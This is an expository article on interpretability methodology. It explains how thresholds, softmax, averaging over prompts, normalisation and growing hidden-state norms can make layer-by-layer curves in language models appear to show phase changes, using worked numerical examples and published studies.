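# How metric choices create apparent phase changes across the layers of a neural network

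## What a layer-by-layer analysis measures

A large language model is a stack of processing steps, called layers, that turns a text into a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Current models have from a couple of dozen layers to more than a hundred. In a layer-by-layer analysis, researchers compute some quantity from the model's internal state after each layer and plot it against the layer number. If the curve bends or jumps, they often conclude that the model starts a new kind of computation at that depth. They call this boundary a phase change or phase transition, and its layer number the transition layer.

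Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, report a sharp transition near the middle of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, after which the layers mostly refine the prediction of the next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 into "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" regions. If such boundaries are properties of the model, engineers could use them to decide which layers to trim, and auditors to decide where to look for reasoning that never reaches the output. Boundaries created by the measuring procedure would mislead both groups.

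### From text to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned vector for each one. From then on it keeps one vector per token position. This vector is the hidden state, and in Llama 3.1 70B it is 8,192 numbers long. Write h(l) for the hidden state that enters layer l. The layer computes an update from it and adds the update on:

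h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

F has its own weights in every layer and consists of two parts. An attention block copies information from earlier token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the hidden state, so there is also a halfway state inside each layer, after attention and before the MLP. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll the recursion to show that the hidden state at any depth equals the starting vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Some resemblance between neighbouring hidden states is built in because they differ by a single addition.

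Both parts of F normalise their input before they use it, hence the name "pre-normalisation transformer". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual methods. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both methods remove the vector's original length, leaving mostly its direction. The residual stream itself is not normalised, so its length can grow.

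After the last layer, L, the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row per token in the vocabulary:

z = W · Norm(h(L))

The entries of z are scores called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)). With three tokens and logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 but leaves the ranking the same. A measure based on probabilities can therefore change when one based on ranks does not.

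The model applies the final normalisation and the unembedding only to h(L). Training penalises bad predictions at the output, but it doesn't require the vector after layer 20 to give a meaningful result when the same operations are applied to it. An analyst who wants a number for layer 20 therefore has to choose a method for computing it.

### The chain behind every curve

Every layerwise curve comes from the same sequence of steps. The researcher picks a hidden state, normalises it (or leaves it alone), projects it onto something readable, compares the result with a reference, averages over tokens and prompts, and names a transition layer. Each step involves a choice that the model does not determine.

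The analyst first chooses which activations to measure. These can be the residual stream after each full layer, the intermediate state after attention, or only the update F(h(l)). The analyst can measure them at the last token of a prompt or at every token.

An example with two-coordinate vectors shows how much normalisation matters. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4) after one layer and (30, 40) after the next. The straight-line distance between them is 45, which may well be the largest jump on a plot of "change per layer". Yet the angle between them is zero, and after RMSNorm the two vectors are identical. Barez and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations, reasoning that for a fixed input it amounts to an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) with a single scaling factor. This simplification is reasonable for decomposing one hidden state, but it is harder to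 justify for a curve over layers, which compares hidden states with different scaling factors.

For the projection, some researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the hidden state. Others use a lens, which is any map from an intermediate hidden state to a distribution over the vocabulary. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's own last step to the intermediate state. Others skip the projection and compare the raw vectors. The reference can be the model's final prediction, the correct answer, the neighbouring layer, or the same layer's response to a different text.

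Averaging token vectors before computing a metric can determine whether a pattern appears across layers at all. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tracks a clustering score, computed from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, through the layers of 21 models. When the researchers compute the score from individual tokens, it peaks at about 0.85 to 0.91 in the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models. When they first average the hidden states of each sentence into one vector, the score in those models peaks at only 0.41 to 0.56, in the early layers. In three other families, BLOOM, OPT and XGLM, the sentence-level score is zero at every layer. Someone who started with sentence averages would therefore have found a sharp early phase in the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models and none in the other three families.

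Averaging over prompts can produce a curve that matches no single prompt. If a quantity jumps from 0 to 1 at layer 20 on half the prompts and at layer 60 on the other half, the mean rises by one half at each of those layers, even though each prompt has only one transition. When Csordás and colleagues skip a layer and measure the effect on later ones, they take the maximum over tokens and prompts. This is sensible because some late layers might matter only rarely, but it produces a different curve from the mean.

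Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) provide a good example of the whole chain, from measurement to phases, in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. They studied eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For every layer they trained a lens, an affine correction that brings the layer's prediction as close as possible to the final one. They decomposed each correction matrix into its directions, kept the strongest k per cent, and scored how well the directions at one layer line up with those at the next. They smoothed the resulting profile, cut it at its midpoint and searched each half for one bend. Then they pooled the results for k = 5, 10 and 15 per cent. This produced three phases, which on average cover 20, 59 and 21 per cent of the model's depth.

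Lombardo and colleagues found that the bends move by only one to three layers as k changes, and that values of k outside the chosen range give similar positions. This is evidence that the boundaries don't depend on how many directions one keeps. But a search for one bend in each half of a profile will tend to return two bends, and therefore three phases, even when the profile is a smooth hump. The profiles they found are roughly smooth humps. Single-peaked curves of the generalised normal family, which have a rise, a flat top and a fall but no special boundary layers, fit them well (R² of at least 0.9 for most models). The share of positions at which the lens already ranks the model's final token first also rises continuously through all three phases. The effective rank of the hidden states, roughly the number of directions they occupy, does support the division, since it grows in the first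 phase, levels off in the second and shrinks in the third. The three phases may therefore be a fair summary of a gradual process, but it remains open whether the model has boundaries at those layers.

### Three things that go by the name of phase change

Part of the trouble is that the phrase covers three different claims.

The weakest claim from a layer-by-layer analysis is that a metric changes more across one range of layers, such as 38 to 42, than elsewhere. Anyone can check this by looking at the plot, and it holds for that metric, computed in that way.

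A stronger reading borrows from mathematics and physics, where a transition can be a true discontinuity: the quantity does not approach its value at the critical point, however close one gets to that point. No layerwise analysis can establish this, because one cannot get arbitrarily close to a layer. The only state between the input of layer 40 and the input of layer 41 is the one after attention. The function 1 / (1 + exp(−10(l − 40.5))) is smooth, but sampled at whole numbers it goes from 0.007 at layer 40 to 0.993 at layer 41, which looks like a jump on a plot. Both a smooth curve and a discontinuous one can pass through any finite set of points, so measurements from a few dozen layers cannot show which is correct. It is also unclear whether the question is meaningful for an object that exists only at whole-numbered depths.

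The last meaning of "phase change" is that the layers before the boundary do a different kind of computation from the layers after it. Only this one of the three meanings is a claim about how the model is organised. Either this change or a steep curve can occur without the other.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, raised the same issue for ResNet-50, an image classifier that also works by adding updates. They asked whether its successive layers keep refining one representation or at some point change it fundamentally. They trained a linear probe on the output of each of its sixteen blocks to predict what the picture shows. The probes' error falls almost steadily, from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last. But ResNet-50's designers built in three boundaries where the representation doubles its number of channels. The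 error goes from 0.88 to 0.87 across the first, from 0.76 to 0.77 across the second, and from 0.51 to 0.41 across the third, so only the third is visible in the curve. A change of format is not quite a change in the kind of computation, but these boundaries are the closest thing here to known transitions against which to check the probe curve.

Supporting the strong claim requires a consequence that would follow from a change in kind but not from a steep curve. The obvious way to look for one is to intervene on the model and see what happens. Csordás and colleagues first describe the bends in their initial curves as signs of "a possible phase change" and only then remove layers to see what depends on them.

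### Present, decodable, used

Suppose a measure of some fact, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural, rises sharply at layer 15. This usually supports the claim that the particular readout used can decode the fact at that layer, but not that the information is present only from layer 15 on or that the model uses it there.

Measuring how much information is "present" in each layer, in the strict sense, hardly ever gives an interesting curve. The data-processing inequality states that if Y is computed from X, and Z from Y alone, then Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. All the hidden states of a layer together are a function of those of the layer before, so the total information about the input can stay level or fall with depth but never rise. (It can rise at a single token position, because attention brings in information from other positions.) Pimentel, Valvoda and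 colleagues (2020) show in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that, under the mild assumption that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, the output of the language model BERT holds exactly as much information about grammar as the raw sentence does. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a longer hexadecimal dump of the photograph's file. The dump contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the photograph.

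With depth, then, the information becomes easier for a given tool to extract. How easy depends on the tool, and researchers disagree about which tool to prefer. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the best-performing probe, since a better probe gives a tighter lower bound on the information in the vector. Barez and colleagues advise the simplest probe that works, because a powerful one may itself compute the property from fragmentary information. Both positions seem right about their own question. An ideal probe that saw all positions at once would score about the same at every layer that has kept the information, while a weak one would score low until the information takes a form it can use. The height of a jump in a layerwise curve, and perhaps its location, therefore depends partly on the probe.

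Even when a probe reads information cleanly from a layer, the model may not use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which a model gives a wrong answer. In one test condition, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74 per cent of those cases, 37 times the rate of chance.

Testing whether a network uses the information in a hidden state requires an intervention. The most common is activation patching, which involves running the model on two inputs, copying a hidden state from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes accordingly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) applied both patching and probes to the layers of a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects in simple images. The network reads its answer from a summary position called the CLS token. Probes could decode the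 count from this token with over 90 per cent accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only when done in the last layers. At the positions of the objects themselves, patching in the middle layers could flip the answer even though probes recovered the count poorly. By the final layers, probes decoded the count well at those positions, but patching them had no effect. The layer at which the network seems to "know" the count can therefore be middle or late, depending on the position and on whether it is probed or patched. Huang and Chang offer an account of how attention might move the count between positions, which they call preliminary.

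The most controlled evidence comes from Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer to close nested brackets correctly, a task in which every relevant variable is known. A probe could read the nesting depth from the hidden states (with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task), but deleting the directions that encode depth did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.97, compared with 0.01 for blocking a random link. Patching located the decisive step in the second layer's attention block. Copying in a correct hidden state had no effect just before that block but fully repaired the model's answer just after it. The patching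 result therefore also jumps, from 0 to 1 across half a layer, but it measures the effect on the model's own answer.

Further interventions inside the attention mechanism showed that the depth and distance directions do help determine where attention goes, so it was premature to conclude that the model did not use them. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that a model that performs as well after a deletion as before may have had a second copy of the information or another route to the same result. A deletion that leaves performance unchanged is therefore weaker evidence than one that reduces it. Both still provide evidence about use, which a decodability curve cannot, however steep it is.

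## How thresholds turn gradual change into a jump

The best-known dispute over such jumps concerns the size of language models, not their depth. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, credit Wei and colleagues with cataloguing 137 such abilities. On a plot of test score against model size, the score stays near chance and then climbs steeply. Researchers infer phase changes inside a model from the same kind of plot, with layer number in place of model size.

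*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

### Scoring rules that produce jumps

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and p rises steadily as models grow. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens are right, and errors on different tokens are independent, the expected score is p^L. For a ten-token answer, the expected score is about 0.001 when p is 0.5, 0.11 when p is 0.8, 0.35 when p is 0.9, and 0.60 when p is 0.95. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 0.11 to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 0.49.

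Scoring by token edit distance instead removes the bend. This metric counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the answer. Its expected value is roughly L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises. For the same four accuracies, it goes from 5 to 2, 1 and 0.5. Small test sets make the exact-match curve look even sharper. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a true score of 0.001 will usually get nothing right, so it appears to lack the ability altogether.

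Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped at the largest model size. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement looked smooth. When they added test questions, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts.

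"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. It computes an emergence score for every combination of task, metric and model family by dividing the range from worst to best result by the typical step from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a separate list of jumps annotated by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for over 92 per cent. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The significance of that share depends on how many tasks use these two metrics, since a widely used metric will account for most of the jumps whether they are real or not. A direct comparison of metrics on Google's LaMDA models avoids that problem. On tasks where these models jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared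 under the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately by changing the metric. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and reconstruct it, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of pictures with an error below a cutoff, that share rose sharply at a certain network size for suitable cutoffs. They got similar jumps from image classifiers by counting a success only when the network classified several pictures in a row correctly.

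"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" concludes that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but explicitly leaves open the possibility that language models have real ones. It also warns that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a few jumps will turn up by chance. Chance jumps can also appear in layer plots when a researcher tries several metrics, thresholds and prompt sets on one model.

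### The same arithmetic across layers

Schaeffer and colleagues compare models of different sizes and do not discuss layers, so applying their argument to depth is an inference. The arithmetic still applies, because a threshold distorts a rising number in the same way whatever is on the horizontal axis. But the argument also assumes that the underlying quantity changes smoothly. For model size, scaling laws provide independent evidence of this, since a model's average loss falls as a power of its size. No comparable law exists for depth. The closest evidence comes from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* by Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), who decoded a prediction from every layer of models with up to 20 billion parameters and found a strong tendency for these predictions to converge smoothly to the final one. Gradual change is therefore a reasonable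 default, but a particular model can still depart from it.

A worked example shows how much the softmax alone can do. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a model with 40 layers. At every layer the 49,999 wrong tokens are tied, and the correct token's logit lead over them grows by exactly 0.5 per layer. After layer l the lead is 0.5·l, and the correct token's probability is

p = exp(0.5·l) / (exp(0.5·l) + 49,999)

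| Layer | Logit lead | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.002% | −10.8 | −10.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.02% | −8.3 | −8.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.3% | −5.8 | −5.8 |
| 17 | 8.5 | 9% | −2.4 | −2.3 |
| 22 | 11 | 55% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 26 | 13 | 90% | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 15 | 98% | −0.02 | 4.2 |
| 40 | 20 | 99.99% | −0.0001 | 9.2 |

Every layer in this model raises the log-odds of the correct token by the same amount. On a plot of probability, however, the token seems to be absent for the first dozen layers. Its probability then rises from about 9 per cent at layer 17 to 90 per cent at layer 26, and hardly changes after layer 30. Many readers would divide the model into three phases based on this plot.

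The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal the lead minus ln(49,999), or 0.5·l − 10.8, so they rise in a straight line across the layers. The probability is an S-shaped function of the log-odds, with its midpoint where the lead reaches 10.8, between layers 21 and 22. The size of the vocabulary therefore helps set the "transition layer". With 1,000 tokens the midpoint would fall near layer 14, and with 150,000 near layer 24, even though the lead grows at the same rate.

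The number of layers over which the probability climbs is more informative than where the climb occurs. For the probability to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, the log-odds must rise by 4.4, whatever the vocabulary. At 0.5 per layer, this takes about nine layers. If a measured probability makes the same climb within a single layer, the log-odds rose by at least 4.4 in that layer, so the softmax alone cannot explain the jump.

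Switching to log-probabilities removes the flat early stretch, since in the table they rise steadily from the start. But a log-probability cannot exceed zero, so its curve bends near layer 22 and levels off, and a reader could mistake that bend for the point at which the model finishes computing its prediction. The KL divergence and other distances also curve in this example, each in a different way. Log-odds stay straight here because the example makes the lead grow by the same amount at every layer. There is some reason to treat them as the natural scale for a transformer, since, normalisation aside, each layer's contribution to the residual stream becomes a contribution to the logits. Still, a process that raised the probability by the same amount at every layer would look curved in log-odds.

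### Ranks, crossings and prediction depth

Many layerwise studies report top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the lens ranks the right token first. In the example above, the correct token ranks first from layer 1, so top-1 accuracy jumps from 0 to 1 there, even though the token's probability is still 0.003 per cent. If one wrong token instead has a constant logit 6 above the other wrong tokens, the correct token overtakes it at layer 13, at a probability of 1.3 per cent. The transition then appears at layer 13 when measured by top-1 accuracy, but at layer 22 when measured by the 50 per cent mark.

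When accuracy is averaged over many prompts, the jump becomes a slope, which is steeper when the prompts are more similar. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) describes a thresholded benchmark as the probability that a continuous score exceeds a cutoff. For top-1 accuracy, the score is the correct token's lead over the highest-scoring other token, and the cutoff is zero. Suppose this lead is normally distributed across prompts and its mean rises by 0.5 per layer. Top-1 accuracy then climbs from 16 to 84 per cent in four layers if the standard deviation is 1, but takes twelve layers if it is 3. A researcher who uses a narrow set of prompts, such as questions about capital cities, may therefore find a sharper transition in the same model than one who uses ordinary text.

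The correct token's rank can change many layers before its probability does. Suppose the wrong tokens' logits follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the correct token's logit starts at 0 and rises by 0.5 per layer. Its expected rank goes from about 25,000 at layer 0 to 7,900 at layer 4, 1,100 at layer 8, 70 at layer 12 and 3 at layer 16. On a linear axis, nearly all of the change in rank appears in the first eight layers. The token's probability is still below 1 per cent at layer 16 and doesn't reach one half until about layer 26. An analyst who plots rank could therefore correctly report that the answer emerges early, while one who plots probability could correctly report that it emerges late.

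Some researchers report one layer for each token instead of a curve. With a first-crossing measure, this is the first layer at which a quantity passes a threshold. In the example with tied competitors, thresholds of 1, 10, 50, 90 and 99 per cent give layers 13, 18, 22, 27 and 31. The model's properties give no reason to prefer one of these thresholds.

Prediction depth, the other common single-layer measure, is based on the last change in the network's prediction rather than the first success. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) introduced it for classifiers. After each layer, a simple probe assigns an input the class of the other inputs whose hidden states are nearest to its own. The prediction depth is the layer from which every probe agrees with the network's final answer. It was meant to separate "easy" inputs, which the network effectively classifies after a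 few layers, from "difficult" ones that need more. Belrose and colleagues use the layer after which the lens's top-ranked token stops changing. They report that examples which take many training steps to learn also tend to settle in later layers, so the measure does track something about the examples.

When used to locate boundaries, though, prediction depth has the same weakness as exact match, because all the later layers must agree. Suppose that from layer 20 to layer 39 the lens ranks the final token first with probability 0.95 at each layer, independently. The share of tokens with a prediction depth of 20 or less is then 0.95^20, or 36 per cent, rising to 60 per cent for a depth of 30 or less and 77 per cent for 35 or less. A plot of "tokens settled so far" would climb through the last twenty layers, although the agreement at each layer is constant. Real layers are not independent, since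 neighbouring hidden states resemble each other, so the distortion is probably smaller. But one late flip between two nearly tied candidates is enough to move a token's prediction depth from layer 20 to layer 39.

### Near-zero probability as "not yet decided"

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied why a model often uses a word after being told to avoid it. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers numbered 0 to 27, on 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana used the logit lens to compute the forbidden word's probability at each layer. In layers 0 to 21, the probability curves all overlap near zero, which Rana takes to mean that the model has not yet "decided" on any token and that conditions and outcomes do not differ meaningfully. The curves separate sharply in layers 22 to 27. On prompts where the word was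 very likely to begin with, its final probability is 0.86 when the model uses the word and 0.22 when it avoids it.

A line near zero is not enough to support the "not yet decided" reading. In the 40-layer example, the correct token's probability stays below 1 per cent through layer 12, although by then the token has more than half the lead it needs for even odds. A hundredfold rise, from 0.003 to 0.3 per cent, is invisible on an axis that runs from 0 to 1. If Rana had plotted log-probabilities or log-odds for layers 0 to 21, a level line would have supported the "not yet decided" reading, and a steady climb would have suggested that evidence was building up. A climb would not have been conclusive, because the logit lens can be unreliable in early layers.

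Rana's other experiments allow a partial check. In one, Rana used activation patching to replace the hidden state at the position where the answer begins with the one from a run without the prohibition. Up to layer 17, the patch had no effect on the forbidden word's final probability. At layers 20 and 21, where the lens shows no difference between the conditions, the patch already lowered that probability by at least 0.05 in prompts where the model broke the rule. So the hidden states at those layers did differ between the conditions, and later layers used the difference.

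The late surge itself has better support. Rana also split the forbidden word's final logit into each layer's contribution. On the high-probability prompts, the MLP block in the last layer adds 9.7 logits when the model obeys and 12.4 when it doesn't, around twenty times the 0.5 per layer in the worked example. These are contributions to the word's own logit, not to its lead over other tokens, and a block that raised every token's logit by 10 would change no probabilities. Even so, they suggest that the last layers contribute an unusually large share of the word's rise, and that the softmax alone doesn't explain the steep end of the curve.

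### When averaging hides a real jump

Thresholds make gradual change look sudden, and averaging over prompts can do the reverse. If the correct token's probability jumps from 0 to 1 within a single layer on every prompt, and that layer is equally likely to be any from 11 to 30, the mean rises steadily by 5 percentage points per layer for twenty layers. The mean would look the same if the probability rose gradually at that rate on every prompt. The smoothly rising top-1 share that Lombardo and colleagues found across their three phases could likewise come from many tokens that each switch abruptly at a different depth.

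A histogram of the individual values at each layer helps distinguish jumps from gradual change, because prompts that jump cluster at the two ends and prompts that drift fill the middle. The histogram should use log-odds or something similar, since a probability crosses the middle of its range within a few layers if the log-odds rise quickly, even without a jump. Aligning the prompts on their own crossing layers before averaging recovers real jumps but also creates false ones. If the curves are flat apart from random noise, aligning them on the first layer above a high threshold produces a spike at that layer, because the threshold selects high values there.

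There is a similar debate about model size. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang reanalyzed two leaderboard snapshots, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition with size on any of twelve benchmarks. This is evidence against a single size at which models in general acquire an ability. It is much weaker evidence against jumps within individual model families, because families that jumped at different sizes would also average out to a smooth curve.

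### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Berti and colleagues reject the claim that the jumps disappear. One of their objections is that Schaeffer and colleagues draw some accuracy curves on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent looks gentle. Berti and colleagues ask why that rise should not count as a jump. This disagreement is mostly about the word "jump". For a five-token answer, 10 per cent exact match corresponds to a per-token accuracy of 0.63, so a user sees a sharp jump when the per-token score rises only moderately. The GPT-3 data include no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so they can't show what happens in between.

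Their deeper objection to edit distance is that a score can be smooth because it measures something easier than the ability in question. If a model answers 2724 to the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724, one edit corrects it, yet the answer is off by 7,000. They also consider the cutoff of 100 for the emergence score too strict and think that values from 20 to 100 might qualify. Their example is less convincing, because four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent have an emergence score of 8.5, which is below even the looser cutoff of 20.

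In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested them at intervals on twelve datasets, and plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions on the training text. On eight datasets, the scores improved from the start. On the other four, which consist of exam questions (MMLU and C-Eval) and mathematical word problems (GSM8K and a Chinese translation), models of all three sizes stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. For the two exam datasets, they repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and the tipping point remained with both.

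The softmax is a poor explanation for this result. If 50,000 tokens are tied, giving one of them a logit lead of 0.5 raises its probability from 0.002 to 0.003 per cent. With four options, the same lead raises it from 25 to 35 per cent, which is easy to see. A flat line at 25 per cent therefore means that the correct options had, on average, hardly any lead. Du and colleagues found a change of slope rather than a jump, since scores stay flat while the loss is above 2.2 and rise gradually once it falls below that.

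They also dispute Schaeffer and colleagues' use of the Brier score. On four-option questions with evenly distributed answers, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, and one that always gives each option a quarter scores 0.75. A model that moves from the first strategy to the second therefore shows a large, smooth improvement without having learned anything about the questions. They read the LaMDA results as showing that only the largest model did better than uniform guessing, though this reading rests on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the score. If the guess is right, the smooth curve mostly shows models getting less overconfident, and the ability still appears only in the largest model.

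Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) take a third position in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They suspected that researchers see jumps because they usually train one model per size, so at each size they trained many models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. In one task, they trained 200 small transformers per size to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that failed and one that mostly succeeded. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs and their average accuracy rose gradually. A researcher with one run per size could have found a jump or a smooth trend, depending on the seeds.

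Exact match alone could have produced the two groups, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the answer, and still found them. They also found clusters in a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last attention layer and output matrix with 80 different seeds and retraining it on a mixture that was 10 per cent exam questions. Across seeds, the loss on MMLU formed separate clusters (p < 0.001 in a test for a single peak), while the loss on the training text had one smooth peak. In some mixtures, clusters appeared in the continuous score but not in accuracy. A continuous score can still create artefacts, as the probability in the 40-layer example does. But a log loss doesn't flatten small probabilities as a probability plot does, so the clusters are hard to attribute to the metric.

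Zhao and colleagues compare training runs, not layers. The equivalent across layers would be a real jump on each prompt, but at a layer that varies between prompts, so that the average rises smoothly. Their data do not show that transformers behave this way, but an analyst with only the mean curve cannot rule it out.

A jump that disappears under a smooth metric may still reflect an abrupt change in what the layers compute. Suppose one layer performs a new operation that cuts the loss on one token in twenty from 4 to 0.1 and leaves the other nineteen unchanged. The average loss falls by about 0.2 at that layer, which is easy to overlook on a curve that falls by similar amounts elsewhere. If a jump in probability becomes a straight line in log-odds, there is one less reason to believe in a boundary, but the straight line isn't evidence that the layers on either side of it compute in the same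 way.

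## Growing vector length and outlier dimensions

Hidden-state vectors usually get longer with depth, and in many models a few of their thousands of coordinates are far larger than the rest. Either property can make the distance between layers rise, fall or jump while most of the vector changes steadily. This can happen before the researcher applies any lens or cutoff.

### Why hidden states lengthen

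When a layer adds an update u to the hidden state h, the new squared length is

|h + u|² = |h|² + |u|² + 2 · |h| · |u| · cos(h, u)

An update u that is orthogonal to the hidden state h makes h longer. An update shortens h only if it points backwards enough that the cosine between u and h is below −|u| / (2|h|). Figliolia and Millidge (2026) argue in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that successive updates are unlikely to do this consistently in a space with thousands of dimensions, so h grows by default. Early in training, when the updates still point in roughly the direction of the original token vector, the length of h can grow almost in proportion to the number of layers.

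Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that hidden states in the trained 48-layer model GPT2-XL lengthen by about 4.5 per cent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41. Uncorrelated updates of the same size would produce much less growth, so the updates must partly point along the existing hidden state. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) also reports growth across the layers of Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. However, Heimersheim and Turner found that the length fell in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

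*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that the added length has little effect on what the next layer computes, because each layer normalises its input. A distance that includes length can therefore show a large change that barely affects the next layer's computation.

### Euclidean steps and angles

Researchers usually measure the change from one layer to the next by the Euclidean step, which is the length of the update, |u|, or by the angular step, which is the angle between the old and new hidden states. Three hypothetical networks illustrate how much the two measures can disagree. In all three, every update is orthogonal to the hidden state it is added to.

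In network A, the hidden state starts at zero and all updates have the same length. After l updates, the hidden state is √l times as long as one update, so the next update turns it by arctan(1/√l). In network B, the hidden state grows by 5 per cent per layer, so each update is 0.32 times as long as the current hidden state. In network C, the hidden state starts at zero and the updates have lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on. The table gives each Euclidean step as a multiple of the step in the first row.

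| Layer | A: Euclidean | A: angle | B: Euclidean | B: angle | C: Euclidean | C: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45° | 1 | 18° | 1 | 63° |
| 5 | 1 | 24° | 1.2 | 18° | 3 | 39° |
| 10 | 1 | 18° | 1.6 | 18° | 5.5 | 29° |
| 30 | 1 | 10° | 4.1 | 18° | 15.5 | 18° |
| 48 | 1 | 8° | 9.9 | 18° | 24.5 | 14° |

Networks A, B and C have no phase boundaries, but where each appears to change most depends on the metric. Network A's vector moves the same Euclidean distance in every layer, but most of its change in angle happens in the early layers. Network B looks uniform by angle, but its Euclidean steps grow about tenfold over 48 layers, so a plot of them suggests that the most important changes happen near the end. Network C appears to change most in the late layers on one plot and in the early layers on the other.

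*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) states the general relation, which is the law of cosines:

|x − y|² = |x|² + |y|² − 2 · |x| · |y| · cos θ

If all the vectors had the same length, Euclidean distance would depend only on the angle between them, and both measures would rank any set of changes identically. When the rankings differ, it is because the vectors differ in length. A researcher who finds a bend in a Euclidean curve can easily check whether vector length caused it by plotting the angle and the vector lengths beside the curve.

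The angle is the better measure of change in what the next layer receives. The Euclidean step is still useful for measuring how much a layer adds. A common compromise is the ratio of the update's length to the hidden state's length, |u|/|h|, which equals the tangent of the angle when the update is orthogonal to the hidden state.

Angles in real models don't follow the pattern in network A. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured them in Pythia-410m, a small open model, on ordinary web text. For 99.6 per cent of tokens, the first and last layers turn the hidden state by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers each turn it by around 26 degrees. For the other 0.4 per cent, the hidden state hardly changes in the middle layers. Those that Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents.

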